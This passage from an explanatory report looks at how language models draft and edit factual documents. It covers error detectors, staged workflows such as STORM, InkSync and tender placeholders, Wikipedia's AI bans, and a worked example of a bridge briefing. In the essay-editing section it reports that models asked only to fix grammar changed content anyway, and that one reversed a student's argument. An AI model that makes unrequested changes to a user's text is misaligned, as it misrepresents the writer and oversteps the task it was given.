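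People may also ignore warnings, as some doctors did when they signed dictated notes without filling in the conspicuous blanks. Those blanks always marked a real gap, whereas four out of five alarms in the example of 120 claims are false. Hobbs and Hinson argue that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms. This is plausible, but their study had no human editors.

The opposite danger is false confidence in text without a flag. Sarti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that careless use of automatic quality estimates can mislead users. Simple arithmetic shows when this would matter. Suppose three editors work on the draft with 4 errors, and that an editor who checks a flagged claim always recognises an error:

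| Editor's usual catch rate | Errors left without the detector | Errors left if the editor checks only flagged claims | Errors left if the editor also checks the rest as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The detector helps the first editor greatly, even if that editor trusts it completely. The third editor would leave twice as many errors by relying on it. A careful editor should therefore use a detector as an extra check and still compare the unflagged claims with their sources. The last column assumes that the editor and the detector miss different errors, which is optimistic if both overlook plausible errors.

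### Shared mistakes, combined sources and omissions

Adding a second detector helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two detectors that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same ones. A model checking its own draft from memory is an extreme case, since it will probably accept a wrong date it learned in training. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which a different model found errors missed by a reviewer running the same model as the writer, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

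Combining models from different companies doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Hobbs and Hinson's system combined three and scored 80.0% on a sample of 2,992 claims, compared with 79.6% for the strongest of the three alone. That difference could easily be due to chance. The models may share many mistakes, or the rule for combining them may lose some of the benefit.

Claims that draw on several sources are harder still. "The council can afford the repairs this year" might depend on the inspection report, a contractor's estimate and the council's accounts. A detector that compares the claim with one passage at a time is likely to flag it even if it is true, because no single passage contains it. The benchmark supplies only one text per claim, so Hobbs and Hinson switched off the part of their system that weighs several sources. Their scores therefore don't measure how well it handles such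 claims.

People also find it difficult to check such claims. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), annotators with PhD-level training tried to verify reports by deep research agents. They were often slower and made more errors when a report was outside their speciality, even if it was still about language model research, and some claims could have taken hours to check. Human errors also make detectors' test scores less reliable, because the tests compare the detectors' output with human labels.

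None of these methods is designed to find omissions, because they score only the words in the draft. An editor could reverse the comparison by splitting the inspection report into claims and having the software look for each one in the briefing. That would reveal that the briefing omits the closure to cyclists, but it would also flag every detail about bolts and handrails that the writer left out on purpose. The editor would have to decide which omissions matter.

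## How can the work be divided between writer and model?

Detectors and editing are usually applied after a model has chosen the facts, their order and the conclusion. A staged workflow lets a person make some of those decisions earlier, when they are easier to change. Some designs put research and an outline before the draft. Others have the writer approve each edit separately, or have a person write and the model edit.

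### Research and an outline before the draft

STORM, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2024, writes Wikipedia-style articles. It first uses existing articles on related subjects to identify different perspectives on the new topic. For each perspective, one model generates questions and another answers them from web pages. The system then builds an outline from the answers and writes the article with citations.

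Experienced Wikipedia editors rated a larger share of articles as well organised for STORM than for a simpler system, by 25 percentage points, and a larger share as broad in coverage, by 10 points. The simpler system also searched the web and worked from an outline, so the improvement probably came from STORM's questions rather than from having an outline. The editors noticed that bias in the sources carried over into the articles, and that STORM sometimes connected unrelated facts. Checking each citation would not reveal either fault, because every fact could still match its source.

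STORM's user makes no decisions between requesting an article and receiving it. Its 2024 successor, Co-STORM, lets the user watch several models discuss the subject and join in. In a user study, 70% of participants preferred Co-STORM to a search engine and 78% preferred it to a chatbot that retrieves sources, but these figures don't measure accuracy. The tests of AI-Q showed that the model that writes the report can still add errors after the research is finished.

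### Reviewing the plan

Many AI tools now show the user a plan before or alongside the result. A plan for the Aldermere briefing might be to summarise the inspection report, multiply the number of corroded cables by the repair cost, compare the total with the budget and recommend how to pay. The plan takes a minute to read, and a mistake is much easier to fix there than in 20 finished pages.

However, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) warn that people may accept a plan as uncritically as any other AI output, particularly if it seems coherent. They tested ways to prevent this in an experiment with 214 participants, who used AI for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before some participants could review the draft, they had to answer short questions about the plan:

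| Group | What participants had to do | Example for the Aldermere plan |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Identify what the plan takes for granted | The plan assumes that the council will repair the bridge, not replace it. |
| What if | Work out how the result would change if a step changed | What if the costs came from a contractor's quotation? |
| Both | Answer the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions | Both of the above |
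| Neither | Review the output without such questions | – |

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question seemed ineffective or even harmful, so adding more checks does not necessarily make people more careful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

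All four groups worked with plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether having a plan is better than having none. A plan also contains few of the facts that will appear in the draft, so someone could question every assumption in the Aldermere plan and still receive a briefing that mentions three corroded cables.

### Accepting edits one at a time

A chatbot asked to change a document typically returns a complete new version, so the writer has to find the differences. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 professionals in the United States, about 80% of whom used chatbots for editing. Most copied the changes they wanted into their own document by hand, but 17% said they copied the whole new version.

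Researchers, mostly at Salesforce, built an editor called InkSync that handles each change separately. For every suggestion, the model must supply the exact words to be replaced, the new words, and a label stating whether the new words add information. If the original words don't appear in the document, the software discards the suggestion. Otherwise it underlines the passage, shows the inserted and deleted words in colour, and waits for the writer to accept or dismiss the change. Text outside the accepted edits stays as it was, which avoids the unrequested changes that DELEGATE-52 measured.

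InkSync also has three safeguards against false information:

1. A warning appears on any suggestion that the model has labelled as adding information.
2. The writer can ask to verify the suggestion, and InkSync offers search queries for doing so.
3. An auditor can later see all the generated text that remains in the document and check it.

The safeguards were needed even for short texts. Laban and colleagues found minor factual errors in 28% of the 200 emails and similar documents from their first experiment, and major ones in 12%. In a second experiment, participants accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits with the verification step, and the audit helped identify up to 73% of inaccurate edits.

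Suppose writers would accept 100 inaccurate edits without help. Verification would reduce that to 56, and if the audit then found 73% of those, about 15 would remain. This is the best case, because 73% is the highest figure reported and the audit may do less well on errors that writers have already missed. A second check is still useful, since more than half of the inaccurate edits got past the first.

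The warning depends on the model labelling its own edits correctly. If a model changed "two cables" to "three cables" while tidying a sentence and labelled the change as adding nothing new, the writer would see the coloured word but no warning. InkSync's tests also used outreach emails, which have few facts. Someone revising a long report might face hundreds of suggestions and could start accepting them without much thought.

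### Leaving gaps for human decisions

Some information exists only in people's heads, and a model that has to produce a complete document may invent it. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system for writing tenders, the formal bids that companies submit for contracts. Where an answer needs a price, the system leaves a placeholder for a person to fill in, so the model doesn't have to invent one. The system divides the job among 44 model roles in six stages, and people can correct the intermediate results at three points. Ordinary code copies the customer's requirements into the document, so no model can reword them.

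In one real bid, an employee worked from the system's draft and rewrote nearly all of it:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the system's answer text that survived in the submitted bid | 7.9% |
| Share of the submitted answer text that matched the system's | 20.5% |
| Median share of an answer that survived | 1.2% |
| Answers of which 20% to 50% survived | 9 of 44 |
| Pricing answers of which any text survived | 0 |

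The first two figures are the same shared text as a percentage of two different documents. The system's answers must therefore have been about 2.6 times as long as the final ones (20.5 ÷ 7.9), so the employee cut a lot of text as well as rewriting. The text the employee kept was mostly technical description.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the draft served as scaffolding. This is plausible, because someone can reword a sentence and keep its facts, but the study doesn't report how long the editing took or whether writing from scratch would have been quicker. It also covers only one bid edited this way and doesn't compare the system with one that guesses the prices. The case for placeholders is that a gap is harder to mistake for a finished answer than an invented price is. But people don't always fill them in, as the blanks left in signed medical notes show.

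The system was also tested on another bid, which the company had written and submitted before the system existed. A language model compared the two versions, rated the system's at least as good in 40 of 55 sections, and flagged only one unsupported claim. The answers it rated worse had 70 specific gaps, and for 48 of them the information was nowhere in the system's files. A better writer could not have filled those 48 gaps, but someone could have asked the staff for the information before drafting began.

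Dividing the work also creates more places for information to get lost. In an early version of the system, 90 of 228 notes from the company's staff never reached the question they concerned. As a result, a binding requirement was missing from all 253 drafted answers. Yu and colleagues fixed most of this by having a model match notes to questions by meaning, which raised the share that reached the right question from 61% to 97.8%. Someone still has to compare the final document with the original request, because every later stage can work correctly and still omit a requirement that was lost earlier.

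### When a person writes and the model edits

When the writer drafts the document and the model edits it, the writer can compare the result with the original, which isn't possible when the model generates the first draft. If the writer has already checked the original, the comparison shows which facts the model left out and which it added and therefore need an explanation.

Dividing the work may also help writers keep their own position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. The share of essays that took no side was nearly 70% higher among heavy users. But participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

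Writing the draft first does not protect the text if the model can then revise it freely. The same study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar. They then converted each version into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how far it had moved from the original.

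The students made fairly small revisions, in different directions. The models made larger ones, mostly in the same direction, even when asked to fix only the grammar. In one essay, a student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. It also removed "perhaps", and the argument no longer made sense.

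Changes of wording can also affect the numerical measure, so it doesn't show how many essays ended up with different claims. The models' input included the experts' comments on claims and evidence, which may have led them to change more than the grammar. The example is still a clear warning, because most people would not expect a grammar check to reverse an argument.

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, measured lost and added facts directly. They had models make 163 doctors' replies to patients more empathetic without changing the medical content. A program split both versions into medical facts and compared them in both directions:

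fact recall = original facts that the edited version still contains ÷ all facts in the original

fact precision = facts in the edited version that the original supports ÷ all facts in the edited version

Suppose an engineer writes in a note that two of the Aldermere bridge's eight cables have corroded, that the council should repair them, and that cyclists should stay off the bridge until then. A model makes the note friendlier, keeps the first two facts, drops the third and adds that the work will take six weeks. Fact recall is two out of three, because the warning to cyclists is missing. Fact precision is also two out of three, because the engineer never mentioned six weeks. A single score might not show whether the model dropped a fact or invented one.

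When the model was given a simple instruction to add empathy and keep the meaning, the replies it edited sometimes contained inaccuracies and speculation. After a medical expert reviewed them, Luo and colleagues added explicit limits on what the model could change. The revised instruction gave the best balance of empathy and accuracy. Edited replies also preserved the facts better than replies a model wrote by itself. Editing had an advantage in that comparison, because about 91% of the patients' questions required information from their medical records, which the doctor knew and a model working from the question alone did not.

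### Wikipedia's rule and Wiki Education's advice

English Wikipedia now requires people to write its articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on March 20, 2026, volunteer editors adopted a rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch, according to Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

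Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing and, after reviewing them, use some, provided the model adds no content. They may also use AI to help translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that translators must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and should remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources. In both cases, the editor has another text to compare with the model's output.

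Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports the vote as 40 to 2, crediting 404 Media, but a count of 44 to 2 has also circulated. Adair mentions overwhelming support in a discussion with more than 40 editors, which fits either figure. The editor who proposed the rule recalls in a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper that the community had long been divided but that "the mood was shifting" towards worry (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

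German Wikipedia had gone further a month earlier, when its editors voted 208 to 108 to ban text that a language model has created or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The ban has exceptions for translation and research. These votes are evidence of what editors will accept, but not of whether the permitted uses are safe.

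Wiki Education advises its participants to use AI only for research and feedback, and discourages even the copyediting and translation that English Wikipedia allows. It suggests asking a chatbot to find sources, identify subjects missing from an article and comment on a draft a person has written. The chatbot can still make poor suggestions, but the writer has to open a suggested source before using anything in it. Failing to suggest something also does no harm to text that is already correct.

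The advice draws partly on a small survey from autumn 2025. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous form each time they used AI for their Wikipedia work, and received 102 responses. Students said AI had helped in 87% of the responses that reported using it. They used it to choose articles, find gaps and sources, work out which database held a journal article, and compare their drafts with the assignment's requirements.

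None of the respondents mentioned using AI to draft text. One student had asked for a more casual version of a finished text but discarded the result because it did not express what the student meant.

The 102 responses came from fewer than 102 students, since some filled in the form several times. Wiki Education had told students not to paste in generated text, so those who did may not have reported it. A student who finds a list of sources helpful also can't easily tell which important sources are missing. The survey is good evidence that students find these uses worthwhile, but not that the uses make articles more accurate.

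### A staged workflow for a 3,000-word article

Suppose a local magazine wants a 3,000-word article on the Aldermere footbridge. At 12 claims per 100 words, it would contain about 360 claims. If a typical factual sentence makes three claims, someone has to check about 120 sentences. The writer and the model could divide the work as follows.

**Sources.** The writer lists what the article must cover and asks people who know the bridge what the documents are likely to leave out. The model suggests further sources. The writer opens each one, notes its date and decides whether to use it.

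**Claims table.** The model goes through the chosen sources and proposes claims, each with the exact passage that supports it. A short program confirms that every passage appears word for word in its source, which rules out invented quotations. The writer then judges whether the passage supports the claim:

| Proposed claim | Supporting passage (invented) | Writer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the eight cables have corroded. | "Corrosion in cables 3 and 7. Remaining six sound." | Approve |
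| The footbridge is the oldest bridge in town. | None found | Find a source or leave out |
| The engineer wants the bridge closed to cyclists until the repairs are finished. | "Close to cyclists pending completion of repairs." | Approve and mark as essential |

Wiki Education asks for similar evidence when its detector flags a participant's text, but by then the participant has written the article. In this workflow, the writer can reject a claim before other sentences depend on it. Marking essential claims also helps a later checker notice omissions.

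At the outline stage, the writer decides the order and the conclusion, then assigns the approved claims to sections. Before moving on, the writer asks what assumptions the outline rests on, as in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

The model drafts one paragraph at a time from the claims assigned to it. It puts the claim's number after each sentence and leaves a placeholder wherever a fact is missing. Ordinary sentences are probably a better format for the claims than heavily structured data. When Yu and colleagues converted their system's background notes from prose to a nested format, good answers fell from 23 to 15 out of 31, though some of that difference could be chance. Anyone writing for English Wikipedia would have to draft the paragraphs themselves, because it prohibits generated text even if every claim has a source.

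**Independent check.** Someone who did not build the table compares each sentence with the source itself, because a checker who used only the table would miss claims that the writer had wrongly approved. The checker also makes sure that the draft includes every essential claim and that no conclusion goes further than the evidence.

At sign-off, the person responsible for the article fills or removes the remaining placeholders, compares the whole text with the original request and decides whether to publish it.

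The times below are invented, but they show where most of the work is. Each of the 12 sources takes ten minutes, approving each claim in the table takes two minutes, and checking each finished sentence takes one minute.

| Stage | Error it targets | Time | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Invented, outdated or missing sources | 2 hours | Automatic link checks cut failed links to below 1% in three models. The students' survey measured helpfulness only. |
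| Claims table | Claims that the source does not contain | 4 hours | People checked answers faster when the answers highlighted their evidence. |
| Outline | Omissions and faulty reasoning | 45 minutes | Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance. |
| Drafting | Facts added from the model's memory | 45 minutes | An instruction to leave out uncited information may have raised AI-Q's share of supported sentences slightly. |
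| Independent check | Errors from all earlier stages | 2 hours | InkSync's audit helped identify up to 73% of inaccurate edits. |
| Sign-off | Unfilled gaps and departures from the request | 30 minutes | Doctors removed about half of the significant errors left in dictated notes, but signed some with blanks in them. |

The total is 10 hours, whereas a model can draft the whole document in a few minutes. But if that draft has no citations, and an editor needs five minutes to find evidence for each of its 120 sentences, checking it also takes 10 hours. Much of the time that drafting with a model and then editing appears to save comes from skipping this checking.

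These tests cover single stages, often with other kinds of text. None compares the whole sequence with draft-then-edit on the same article, so the advantage of combining the stages is a reasonable inference that these tests don't measure directly. Simple arithmetic shows how it might work. Suppose that 10% of the 120 claims in the model's table are wrong, that drafting introduces errors into another 3.6 sentences on average, and that a person comparing a claim with its source catches 80% of errors.

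| Checks by a person | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6 |
| Approving the claims table only | 6.0 |
| Independent check of the draft only | 3.1 |
| Both | 1.2 |

If there is time for only the independent check or the approval of the table, the check is the better choice, because it also covers errors that arise during drafting. In this example it takes two hours, while approving the table takes four. Adding the approval removes about 1.9 more errors, so it saves time if an escaped error takes more than about two hours to deal with. As with two detectors, the calculation assumes that the two people don't overlook the same errors.

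### Which documents suit draft-then-edit?

A staged workflow would be excessive for many everyday texts. At an error rate of 3%, an email with six claims has a 17% chance of containing an error, and an editor who catches half of the errors reduces that to 9%. At the same rates, a 3,000-word article with 360 claims would almost certainly still contain an error after editing. Someone checking an email about a meeting they attended can probably catch far more than half of the errors, because they know what happened there.

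Short summaries of finished work are also good candidates for a model to draft. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* found that expert reviewers' decisions about edited abstracts did not depend on whether AI or a human had written the original text. The study concludes that AI abstracts can become about as acceptable as human ones with minimal revision.

Abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted, though this may be partly because the people who edited more were also more careful. The reviewers judged whether an abstract was good enough to accept, which is different from checking each statement against the full paper. Someone editing an abstract of their own paper could easily do that check.

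The choice depends mainly on what the editor can compare the draft with, and on the harm an escaped error could do:

| Document | What the editor can compare it with | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Email about a meeting the sender attended | Their own memory | Draft-then-edit |
| Abstract of the editor's own paper | The paper | Draft-then-edit, with every figure checked |
| Minutes of a recorded meeting | The complete recording | Draft-then-edit, with a line-by-line comparison |
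| Tender response | Company files and what the staff know | Staged, with placeholders for prices and commitments |
| Article on an unfamiliar subject | Sources the editor has yet to find | Staged, starting with the sources |
| Legal brief or medical advice | Case law or the patient's record, plus professional judgment | Staged, with the professional's own answer first |

In the last case, the professional should write down the main points before looking at any draft. A doctor who has already written "ask about pregnancy" or "possible diabetic ketoacidosis" can see at once whether the model's reply leaves it out.
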